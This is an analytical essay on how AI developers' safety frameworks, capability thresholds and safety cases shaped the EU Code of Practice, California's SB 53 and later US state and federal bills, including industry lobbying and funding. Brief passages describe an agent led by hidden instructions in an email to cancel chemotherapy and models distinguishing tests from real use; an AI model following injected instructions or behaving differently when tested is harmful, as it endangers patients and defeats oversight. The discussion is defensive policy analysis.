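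The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It divides the work into governing (setting policy and responsibilities), mapping (working out the context and possible harms), measuring and managing. In May 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write "harmonised" standards for high-risk AI systems. A company that follows such a standard is presumed to meet the parts of the AI Act that the standard covers.

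Safety engineering offered more specialised tools. In a hazard analysis, engineers work out how a system could cause harm and what would prevent it. A safety integrity level sets how reliable a protective function must be. A function that is rarely needed must fail fewer than 1 in 10 times when called on at level 1, and fewer than 1 in 10,000 at level 4. The field also developed the safety case, which must show with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind reviews safety cases before a release.

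### A hospital agent under both methods

Suppose a hospital gives an AI agent access to its email and appointment system. The developer has already tested the underlying model against capability thresholds for catastrophic abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. If the model falls below every threshold, the thresholds require no extra safeguards, whether the agent can cancel operations or only suggest appointment times.

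In a hazard analysis, the hospital starts with the harms it wants to avoid, such as a patient going untreated. One method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), then examines each action the agent controls for four kinds of failure:

| Kind of failure | Unsafe action | Condition | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not acting when needed | The agent doesn't forward a message about chest pain | The patient mentions the pain while asking to reschedule | A nurse reviews messages that the agent has marked as routine |
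| Acting when it shouldn't | It cancels a chemotherapy session | An outsider's email contains hidden instructions | The software requires staff approval for cancellations |
| Acting at the wrong time or in the wrong order | It gives up the old appointment before securing a new one | Another patient takes the new appointment first | The system holds the old appointment until it confirms the new one |
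| Stopping too soon or continuing too long | It tells only half of a clinic's patients about a closure | The email server times out | Staff compare the messages sent with the appointment list |

The hospital can also calculate how good each barrier must be. If the agent marks 50 urgent messages a year as routine, and the hospital will accept one missed message every two years, the nurse may overlook only 1 in 100 of them. A nurse who catches 95% would miss 2.5 messages a year, so the hospital would need to add a second barrier or keep the agent away from patients' messages.

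The hazard analysis and the capability threshold each catch dangers that the other misses. The hospital has no reason to investigate whether the same model could help a stranger design a pathogen. It would also have to revise its analysis whenever it changed the agent's permissions, and every other customer would need its own analysis. A developer can test a dangerous ability once for all its customers, which makes thresholds convenient for laws like SB 53 and the Code that regulate developers.

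*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) can identify causes of harm that a less structured analysis may miss. It recommends using STPA together with thresholds and model tests, and suggests it as a check on what they leave out. At the time, no frontier company described a structured method of hazard analysis in detail.

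### How late the standards were

The best-documented explanation for Europe's choice is that the standards were late. CEN and CENELEC missed the Commission's original deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one in August, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The missing standards were one reason the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems, some of them until August 2028. The first harmonised standard under the Act, on quality management, became applicable only on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

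The Commission had not even requested a standard for general-purpose models by then. It referred developers to the Code, which the drafters had finished about three weeks before the duties began in August 2025. The EU therefore had to postpone the rules that relied on standards, but not those that had a code.

The Code's drafters could work faster than standards committees partly because they could adopt wording that many participants opposed, while the committees seek consensus. European standards take six years on average to develop, and the Commission wants to cut this to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026).

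Even the effort to catch up left little room for general-purpose models. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft approved in an earlier consultation could skip the final vote. But the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the bodies also postponed new proposals not directly linked to the Commission's request. Because the request concerned high-risk systems, a proposal for general-purpose models would probably have had to wait.

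Delay in producing standards explains much less in California. ISO 31000 dates from 2009, and NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 23894 both came out before Anthropic's first policy. Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI, as first enacted, used NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as benchmarks for a company's risk management. California could have taken a similar approach to frontier models.

### Specific dangers and access to models

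The general standards don't name biological weapons or loss of control. An organisation that follows ISO 31000 makes its own list of risks, so two developers could both follow it even if only one considered biological weapons. Company frameworks named these dangers and linked them to decisions through if-then rules. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) used the same form to illustrate proportionate rules.

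The texts document this difference, but its influence on lawmakers is an inference. The difference also shrank in July 2024, when NIST published a companion document on generative AI that listed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the risks. A legislature can also name the dangers itself and take the method from a standard.

A better argument for the companies' approach is that developers have to prepare for abilities that no model yet has. Stelling and colleagues point out that older industries improved their safety practices by learning from accidents, but this may not work for AI if the first serious accident is irreversible. Developers can prepare directly by setting thresholds for those abilities in advance. Hazard analysis also looks ahead, but engineers usually apply it to a system whose purpose they know.

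The developers' better access to their own models may have mattered too. *From Principles to Rules* recommends that regulators start with broad principles and closely oversee how developers put them into practice. This advice partly assumes that developers are best placed to invent safety practices and that regulators lack expertise and information. The paper states both assumptions openly and says stricter rules might be preferable if they are wrong.

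The imbalance in access is well documented, but its effect on the choice of vocabulary is conjecture. The imbalance could just as easily have led lawmakers to safety cases. The operator of a British nuclear plant also knows the plant better than the regulator does, and has to make the case that the plant is safe.

### Political acceptability and funding

eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53* reports that when Anthropic endorsed the bill, it cited its Responsible Scaling Policy and system cards as examples of practices it already followed. Anthropic argued that a legal requirement would keep competitors from weakening their safety commitments to gain an advantage. This is direct evidence that one company welcomed a law based on familiar documents. But the industry as a whole did not agree, since business groups opposed the bill, according to the California Assembly.

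In Europe, the idea of a code apparently dates from November 2023, when the French, German and Italian governments opposed untested rules for foundation models. They proposed mandatory codes of conduct and model cards instead, which European standards could later supplement. At least for the time being, they preferred the kinds of documents companies already used.

However, companies did not reject general standards. Anthropic, for example, obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certification in January 2025. Political acceptability therefore better explains why the laws demand so little than why they use the developers' terms.

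The evidence on funding is the weakest. AlgoSoc cites reporting by Politico that billionaires financed policy fellows who promoted concern about existential risk inside the American and British governments. Most of the donors were linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. If the reporting is right, the money helped people with a particular view of AI risk get close to decisions. The reporting doesn't show that the fellows preferred thresholds to hazard analysis, or that officials would otherwise have consulted safety engineers. Establishing an effect on the law would require tracing particular provisions to people who received the money.

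Delay and the lack of named dangers probably explain most of Europe's choice. California faced no comparable deadline, so a more likely explanation there is the appeal of a law that leading companies could largely meet with existing documents.

### The Code as a hybrid

These explanations can give the impression that the developers' vocabulary won outright, but in Europe it didn't. The Code combines several traditions:

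| Part of the Code | Closest precedent |
|---|---|
| Identifying, analysing and evaluating risks, then deciding whether to accept them | General risk management, as in ISO 31000 |
| Monitoring after release and reporting serious incidents | Product law, such as the rules for medical devices |
| Separate responsibility for taking, monitoring and checking risks | Corporate risk governance, especially in banking |
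| Capability tiers linked to safeguards | Company safety frameworks |
| The four specified risks | Company frameworks and older security policy |

In the text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the Code's main process closely follows ISO 31000. A signatory identifies each systemic risk, writes scenarios of how it could cause harm, and estimates the probability and severity of that harm. These estimates can be as rough as "moderate" or as precise as a percentage range and a sum in euros. The signatory uses its tiers only after this step, to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

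The Code's governance rules had little precedent in the companies' frameworks. A company can satisfy them by having risk monitored by an executive who isn't responsible for research or products, and having internal auditors check that work. When Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies, the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was 0%, and seven companies scored 0% on internal audit. CSET concludes that the safety chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices".

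Company influence is easiest to see in the details. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* suggests testing a model after "every four-fold increase in effective compute", the same interval as in Anthropic's first policy. ISO 31000 contains no comparable interval. The final text of the Code leaves the interval open. The first draft also lists among its sources the safety commitments that companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit.

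Companies can still influence the Code because it defines "best practice" as the methods that developers of models with systemic risk accept as the best available. But signatories will often have to go beyond this and use the "state of the art", so companies can't keep the requirements low simply by agreeing among themselves.

SB 53 has a weaker link to the standards. It requires a large developer to describe how it incorporates national and international standards into its framework, according to GovBuddy's *SB 53*, but it doesn't require any particular standard, so a developer could incorporate very little. If its framework promises to maintain ISO/IEC 42001 certification, however, letting the certificate lapse would violate SB 53. A developer can therefore make a standard legally binding on itself in California by committing to it in its framework.

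### Bringing safety cases to frontier AI

Safety cases have brought AI developers' approach closest to that of standards and safety engineering. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced them in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included them in their safety frameworks, and Britain's AI Security Institute made them a research topic in 2024. Safety cases for frontier models usually argue that a model can't cause a given harm, that safeguards would prevent it, or that the model is unlikely to attempt it.

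Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. Most AI safety cases concern the decision to release a finished model. Aviation engineers argue that an aircraft is safe because of choices they made throughout its design, not merely because it didn't crash in tests. A full safety case for an AI model would begin before training, for example with a decision about how to limit the model's knowledge of dangerous biology, and would continue until the developer retired the model.

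Another criticism is that a published template supports the claim "This AI System poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" with evidence but no connecting argument. Even if a model fails all 50 attempts at a simulated attack, its true success rate could statistically be almost 6%. A proper safety case would have to explain why the simulation resembles real attacks and why a success rate that high would be acceptable.

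Some AI safety researchers are sceptical of safety cases. Ryan Greenblatt has argued that they have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case involves collecting evidence of risk throughout development. They accept that a bad one can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company already wanted to do.

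Their criticism of release-only cases is convincing, but the comparison with aircraft is limited. An engineer can explain from the design why a wing will hold, whereas a developer usually can't explain from the training process why a model will behave well. Tests have weaknesses too. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in *International AI Safety Report* that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. Safety cases will therefore have to rely heavily on barriers that work even if the model misbehaves, like the staff approval in the hospital.

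The Code requires a Model Report to justify accepting a model's risks, and this justification already has some of the contents of a safety case. But the Code doesn't prescribe a structured argument that connects each claim to its evidence.

Another way to combine the traditions is to keep the companies' if-then rules but base them on a stated limit for acceptable risk. In the approach Stelling and colleagues use as their benchmark, a developer pairs a measurable sign of danger with a measurable standard for its safeguards. For example, if a model scores above 60% on a test of laboratory skills, its filters must block 99% of dangerous requests. The developer must then show why these two thresholds keep the remaining risk below its limit. Few companies could do this yet, since their frameworks rarely define such a limit in measurable terms.

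### New standards

A European standard on AI risk management is still in development. Portail Qualité's *Fiche technique AI Act standards* lists it among 35 unfinished projects of the committee in charge, which has published 18 documents. In California, SB 813 proposed a state commission to write standards for AI auditors, according to the California Assembly.

A harmonised standard for general-purpose models could eventually replace the Code. The AI Act, as reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, allows developers of models with systemic risk to rely on a code until such a standard is published. The standard would also give them more legal protection, since following the Code doesn't create a presumption that they comply with the Act.

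Replacing the Code with standards wouldn't necessarily reduce the companies' influence, because they can help write standards too. The Commission's October 2026 proposal would also allow wider use of technical specifications from outside the European standards system, which could give industry groups' documents another route into the rules. Openness is also a problem in standard-setting, and European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho has called on the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

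## The researchers and organisations that carried the concepts into law

The concepts reached lawmakers mostly through research institutes, universities and advocacy groups, and a few people worked on several of the main documents. Company employees did not write SB 53 or the Code.

### From the 2023 paper to the Code

Markus Anderljung of GovAI was the lead author of "Frontier AI Regulation", the July 2023 paper that defined frontier models by the danger they could pose. In September 2024 the European Commission appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting of the Code, including Anderljung as vice-chair of the working group on how developers manage risk internally.

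Three of the six main contributors to Anderljung and colleagues' paper worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, though the paper says that authorship implies no endorsement by anyone's employer. It also thanks Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, among others, for their feedback. Bommasani later became a vice-chair of the Code's working group on transparency and a lead writer of the California expert report that SB 53 cites. Marta Ziosi, a vice-chair of the Code's group on identifying systemic risks, later helped write the Carnegie Endowment's report on implementing SB 53.

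The texts overlap as well as the people:

| Proposal in the 2023 paper | The Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks by testing for dangerous capabilities | Full assessment before release | Large developers follow their own framework and publish a summary |
| Have outside experts examine the model | Outside evaluators' reports, or reasons for having none | Large developers disclose how far outsiders were involved |
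| Base deployment on the assessed risk | Proceed only if the developer finds the risk acceptable | Large developers follow their own rules |
| Reassess the model as new information appears | Required | Not required after release |
| Protect whistleblowers | Mostly left to other EU law | Protection for some employees |

This shows that the ideas were in print well before either law, but the first company frameworks also contained several of them. Anderljung's role makes it more likely that the Code drew directly on the paper. However, his working group dealt with internal governance, where the Code goes furthest beyond what companies had been doing, so that part can't be a simple transfer of company practice.

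### METR's catalogue and template

METR, which had advised Anthropic on the first scaling policy, later compared the policies that other companies published. Its "Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies" lists what the policies share, such as capability thresholds, protection of model weights and conditions for halting development. Such a list makes it easier for lawmakers to treat a handful of company policies as an industry norm.

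METR then wrote a framework that any developer could adopt, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). It is written as if by a hypothetical company and draws first on the Code and second on "Common Elements". METR had released an earlier version, based on the Code's third draft, before the Code was final. Company policies helped shape the Code, and METR has now turned the Code back into a model company policy.

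The template fills in much of what the Code leaves open. It suggests these risk tiers, among others:

- **Cyberattack:** the model solves, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours.
- **Chemical and biological weapons:** the model makes non-experts significantly more likely to succeed with a weapon that could kill more than 100 people.
- **AI research:** the model completes, half the time, machine-learning projects that take experts at least eight hours, or it more than doubles researchers' speed.

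These are easier to measure than the companies' own thresholds, which use words like "significantly" and "meaningful". But the weapons tier still depends on company judgement. METR notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each taken precautions because a recent model might have reached the company's own biological threshold. The template, which is designed around European rules, presumes that any model that scores similarly to theirs on tests has reached the tier.

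The template also shares some of the gaps in the companies' frameworks. For harmful manipulation, it has only a note that the developer should define a measurable tier, and its weapons tier leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons, which the Code includes. METR warns that the template may not fully comply with the Code and that its suggested safeguards may be insufficient. Because METR put the text in the public domain, companies can copy it without credit, so its influence will be hard to trace.

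### California's expert group

Newsom convened his working group in September 2024, after vetoing SB 1047. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who was then president of the Carnegie Endowment. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047 and had co-founded an AI company, World Labs.

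The group published its final report on 17 June 2025. It endorsed no particular bill but recommended a "trust, but verify" approach, and about three weeks later Senator Scott Wiener rewrote SB 53 around it. According to Wiener's announcement, the new duties draw on the group's recommendations and "codify" safety commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made voluntarily.

The announcement also quotes the group's report on why the law was needed. The report says that evidence of weapons risks and loss of control had grown, and that the companies' "own reporting reveals concerning capability jumps". The companies therefore supplied part of the evidence of danger as well as the model for the law. Their evidence is fairly credible, because companies have little reason to invent dangers in their own products. The greater risk is that the experts heard less about dangers the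 companies hadn't tested for.

In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside organisation that promotes it and often helps draft it. Two of SB 53's three sponsors, Encode and Economic Security California Action, had also sponsored SB 1047.

### Where the experts went next

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi and colleagues, advises California on how to put SB 53 into practice. It names 18 writers and advisers, and its author notes record that six of them had changed jobs by the time it came out in November 2026:

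| Person | During the work | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Carnegie Endowment | Anthropic |
| Dean Ball (adviser) | Foundation for American Innovation | OpenAI |
| Stephen Clare | Independent | Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker |
| Alasdair Phillips-Robins | Carnegie Endowment | Coefficient Giving |
| Michael Chen | University of Oxford | California Office of Emergency Services |
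| Marta Ziosi | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Ada Lovelace Institute |

One of the people who advised the state on SB 53 now works for the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports and risk summaries that the law requires.

Anthropic (2026) announced on 21 January 2026 that Cuéllar had joined its Long-Term Benefit Trust, while he was still president of Carnegie. This was seven months after the California group's final report and less than four months after Newsom signed SB 53. *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy* (Dastin, 2026) reports that the company made him its first chief global affairs officer on 4 August. Anthropic says the job includes its policy work and its relations with governments.

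These dates show the order of events, but not anyone's reasons. Both appointments came after Newsom had signed SB 53, so the dates are more relevant to the advice on implementing the law than to the law itself.

### Who funds the groups

Much of the money in this field comes from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its main donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving has long been a major funder of GovAI. METR relies on donations and says AI companies don't pay it for evaluations, although they have given it free access to models and computing credits. Economic Security California Action belongs to a network that another Facebook co-founder, Chris Hughes, helped start.

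Open Philanthropy, the main grant-maker, has also had ties to AI companies. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when OpenAI was still a non-profit, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky, whose feedback is acknowledged in the 2023 paper, later joined Anthropic.

A common funder helps to explain why these groups know one another and use the same terms. It is much weaker evidence that the funder shaped any particular clause, because a grant doesn't show what the recipient would have written without it. A donor who holds shares in a company may also want rules that the company dislikes.

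### Direct access to the Code's drafters

In Europe, companies could speak directly to the Code's drafters, so they didn't depend on intermediaries. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, is the most detailed account of this access. Both groups campaign against corporate lobbying. They interviewed insiders, many of them anonymous, and obtained confidential papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to EU governments.

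The Commission's AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations to take part. It invited model developers to separate workshops with the working groups' chairs. Fifteen of the companies on the reported list, nearly half, were American. The other 350 or so organisations attended large online meetings. They submitted questions in advance and voted on them, and the office normally took the ten most popular. Participants couldn't unmute themselves, and sources said that participants never received the promised minutes of the developers' workshops. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft.

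The Commission rejected the charge. A spokesperson quoted in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) said that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had engaged "through the same channels". That is hard to reconcile with workshops for developers only, unless the spokesperson meant that everyone could comment on the drafts. Holding such workshops was reasonable, since developers would have to follow the rules and knew most about their own models. One think-tank researcher cited in the investigation called the arrangement a possible compromise, because the AI Act hadn't required the Commission to include civil society at all. But neither reason explains why the Commission would withhold the minutes.

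Google, by contrast, complained in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025 that other participants "heavily outweighed" developers. Developers were a minority of the organisations taking part, but a large company could assign a whole policy team to the drafts, while many civil society groups had one or two people to follow the entire process.

The lobbying papers help explain why the drafters took discrimination off the Code's compulsory list. Google and Microsoft both asked them, in identical wording, to make "large-scale, illegal discrimination" an optional risk, and the third draft made that change. This doesn't prove that the requests decided the matter, because the drafters also had a legal reason, based on the word "specific" in the AI Act.

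The companies didn't get everything they wanted. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and still refused to sign the final version, which still covered harmful manipulation and added governance duties that few companies had met. The lobbying continued after the third draft. In late June, days before the final text, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access.

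The Commission had also hired consultants to support the drafting. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reports that the two campaign groups complained to the European Ombudsman about two of the firms. Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024, and Intellera belonged to Accenture, which sells generative AI services. A public ethics specialist whom the investigators consulted said such ties weren't illegal and didn't automatically amount to a conflict of interest. Insiders said the consultants arranged meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. Summarising hundreds of comments can affect which ones the drafters notice.

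Formal standard-setting might not have been more balanced. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) describes the European bodies that write AI standards as heavily skewed towards the technology industry.

### Research on industry influence

Researchers have also studied industry influence on AI policy more systematically, mostly in the United States, though not with a focus on SB 53.

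Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts from universities, government and civil society. They define regulatory capture as industry influence that produces policy against the public interest, and they asked which outcomes would count as capture and how companies were trying to achieve them. Agenda-setting, which includes steering debate towards some problems and supplying default standards and measurements, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence through academics in 10, control over information in 9 and status in 7. Influence through status means that officials may defer to people they regard as more expert or more important.

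These numbers show what worries experts, not how often each method works, and Wei and colleagues interviewed nobody from industry. But the most common answer closely matches the route described here, since safety frameworks and capability thresholds are default standards and measurements. They also stress that some industry participation is desirable because regulators need the expertise. Kevin Wei later joined GovAI and helped write the Carnegie report, so the circle of experts on SB 53 includes a leading researcher on capture.

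The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* describes a similar study that used press coverage instead of interviews. Researchers found 27 known patterns of corporate capture in news articles about major AI events. This method can find only the influence that journalists have noticed.

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach grouped statements by theme and found that industry witnesses and senators shared three ideas: AI will bring enormous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American companies must lead it for the good of the country. Some senators also dropped the witnesses' caveats. For example, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that current systems couldn't yet help to cure cancer, but Senator Richard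 Blumenthal later listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

The study shows more convincingly that senators and companies thought alike than that one influenced the other. For example, it notes that NVIDIA's chief scientist and Senator Cory Booker both described AI as a "genie" that was out of the bottle, but Booker did so in the first hearing, two hearings before the NVIDIA scientist. The count of witnesses is also uncertain. Leach says 21 people testified but elsewhere puts industry's share at ten of 16, and the ten appear to include two professors, Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio. Industry may therefore have supplied fewer than half of the witnesses.

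*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence against a simple account of regulatory capture. The team collected 13,698 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, removed very short submissions, duplicates and other unsuitable files, and used language models to extract the sources cited in the remaining 2,664. If companies were overwhelming regulators with technical evidence, their comments should have contained the most citations.

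Companies' comments contained fewer citations than those of any other kind of organisation. A university's comment cited about 2.4 times as many sources as a company's comment of the same length, and about eight times as many research articles. Civil society groups cited about 2.3 times as many sources as companies did. All kinds of commenters commonly cited their own work, but 38 of the 779 commenters accounted for over half of these self-citations. Those 38 included 13 civil society groups and ten businesses.

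Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. The study measures what people submitted, not what officials believed or changed, and a company that can meet officials privately has less need to cite sources in a public comment. The results therefore fit well with the European evidence, where the dispute was about closed workshops and confidential papers.

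### A shared outlook and a company's interests

People who move between these institutions can share a company's view of AI without working on its behalf. One way to tell is by what they did when the companies wanted something different.

The intermediary groups often disagreed with the AI companies. Encode and Economic Security California Action backed SB 1047 when OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. In 2025, during its lawsuit with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, whose general counsel said the demand included messages about SB 53. METR's template includes third-party approval before a company internally uses a model that can automate AI research, which neither law requires. In their statement on the final Code, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the safety chapter's chairs asked the Commission for a dedicated channel for whistleblowers and wanted the AI Office's safety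 unit to grow to 100 staff.

The groups were not generally acting for the companies, but a group can disagree with a company about how strict the rules should be and still agree about which dangers matter. The 2023 paper, METR's template and the sponsors' bills all concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues argue that the international meetings of 2023 had a similar focus, on unforeseen abilities and testing before release, and neglected who controls the technology and who benefits from it. A stricter law based on the same list of dangers would have the same omissions.

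Lawmakers had few people outside the companies to ask about some of these subjects. Designing a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons takes experience with the most capable models, which few people outside the companies and their partners had in 2023. The Code's chairs describe the market for such people as "extremely tight" and praise Britain's AI Security Institute for recruiting from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A government that builds expertise this way will employ more people who learned the subject inside the companies.

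The shortage was less severe for other parts of the work. Auditors already knew how to check whether a company keeps its promises, safety engineers knew how to analyse a hazard, and researchers on discrimination knew how to compare error rates between groups. They didn't need access to an unreleased model to advise on those duties, and many were among the hundreds of organisations that commented on the Code.

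## Later American laws and proposals

New York and Illinois have copied the basic design of SB 53, in which a developer writes its own safety framework and the state enforces it. Bills in Congress increasingly depart from that design, and some would let the government write the rules.

### New York's rewritten law

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before SB 53 became law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that lawmakers amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts that she thought the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

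The amendments replaced much of New York's text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The original act covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs to train, the same two conditions as SB 1047. The final version follows California and drops the cost condition. In this respect the law became slightly broader, because it now covers developers that pass 10^26 operations for $100 million or less.

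New York mainly adds a more powerful regulator. The state's Department of Financial Services can make and enforce rules under the act, whereas California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to definitions. Developers must also report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. New York's department could demand more detailed frameworks, but it would find it harder to impose its own capability threshold, because the act leaves the framework to the developer.

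### Illinois and the outside audit

Illinois enacted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in July 2026. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the required framework must describe "the thresholds used by developers" to identify dangerous capabilities, so the company still chooses them. The law also matches California's in requiring companies to review the framework every year, justify material changes within 30 days and publish a transparency report with each new model.

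The new element in the Illinois law is a yearly audit by an independent third party. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors must have expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflicts of interest, and they must assess the company's internal controls as well as its compliance. The company must publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit report and send both to the state.

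California's legislature had dropped a similar duty from SB 53. New York also dropped one, after months of negotiations with "heavy industry influence", according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. The technology lobby also fought the Illinois bill, but this time without Anthropic and OpenAI.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
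| Final text signed | 29 September 2025 | 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Who sets the capability thresholds | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Main addition to California's design | – | A regulator that can make rules | The audit |

SB 53 relies on companies' own accounts of their compliance. An audit addresses that problem, but it doesn't improve a weak framework. It also gives companies another reason to make vague promises, although a public audit report could embarrass a company whose promises are empty.

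In an October 2026 report for the American Enterprise Institute, John Bailey counted three state laws as in place, but only California's was in force. Evidence of how the other two work in practice won't exist before 2027, or before 2028 for the Illinois audits.

GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) suggests that the three laws look like "an intentionally coordinated set", with each state supplying a different part. New York's history points more towards imitation. Its legislature began with its own definitions and an audit requirement, and the text came close to California's only after the governor intervened. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to implement and publish safety frameworks. But the later two legislatures worked largely from the first law, so the similarity of the three statutes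 is weak evidence that each legislature independently judged this approach best.

Laws that imitate SB 53 have also copied some of its gaps. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares California's and New York's laws with a federal discussion draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act. Both state laws define a catastrophe as harm from a "single incident", and most of their categories of reportable incident require actual harm. The federal draft had neither restriction, so even before the Hugging Face attack, its drafters had removed the main obstacle to reporting such an event. However, the draft was narrower in leaving out the states' category for models that deceive their developers.

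### Who writes the rules in the federal bills

The oversight part of that draft became the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the bill kept California's compute threshold for frontier models but assigned the heavier duties based on a developer's AI spending over the previous 36 months. California uses revenue instead. A spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory that had trained a powerful model but sold almost nothing.

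The July version would also have overridden new state laws on third-party audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best* explains. Trahan's revised version, announced in November, doesn't override stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

By then, the summer's incidents had changed what safety advocates were asking for. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups demanded that "the government, not AI companies" set binding standards. Encode, a sponsor of SB 53, signed the letter, which shows that at least one of that bill's promoters did not consider company-written frameworks enough for a federal law. Encode may not have changed its mind, since it had also backed the stricter SB 1047.

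Representative Sara Jacobs made the same complaint when she and two colleagues, including Republican Celeste Maloy, outlined the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. "Right now, the companies write their own rules," she said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff has introduced a third bill, the MONITOR Act.

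Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three as they stood on 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ most on who decides what counts as safe:

| Text | Who sets the safety standard | Who evaluates the models | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
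| FRONTIER Act, revised | No binding federal standard | Independent verification organisations | Government can block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Government, through its decisions on approval | Independent verification organisations | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce Secretary can block release |

The SAFE AI Act departs furthest from California's design. A developer would have to meet the government's standards even if its own framework set a lower one, and would be liable for unintended actions its models take against third parties. Under that rule, Hugging Face could probably have sought compensation from OpenAI without relying on any promise OpenAI had made. The bill is weakest on timing, because most of its measures would not begin for 18 months, although emergency powers to halt a model would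 begin almost at once. None of the three bills had become law by early December.

### The White House accord

The Trump administration has meanwhile relied on voluntary agreement. *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

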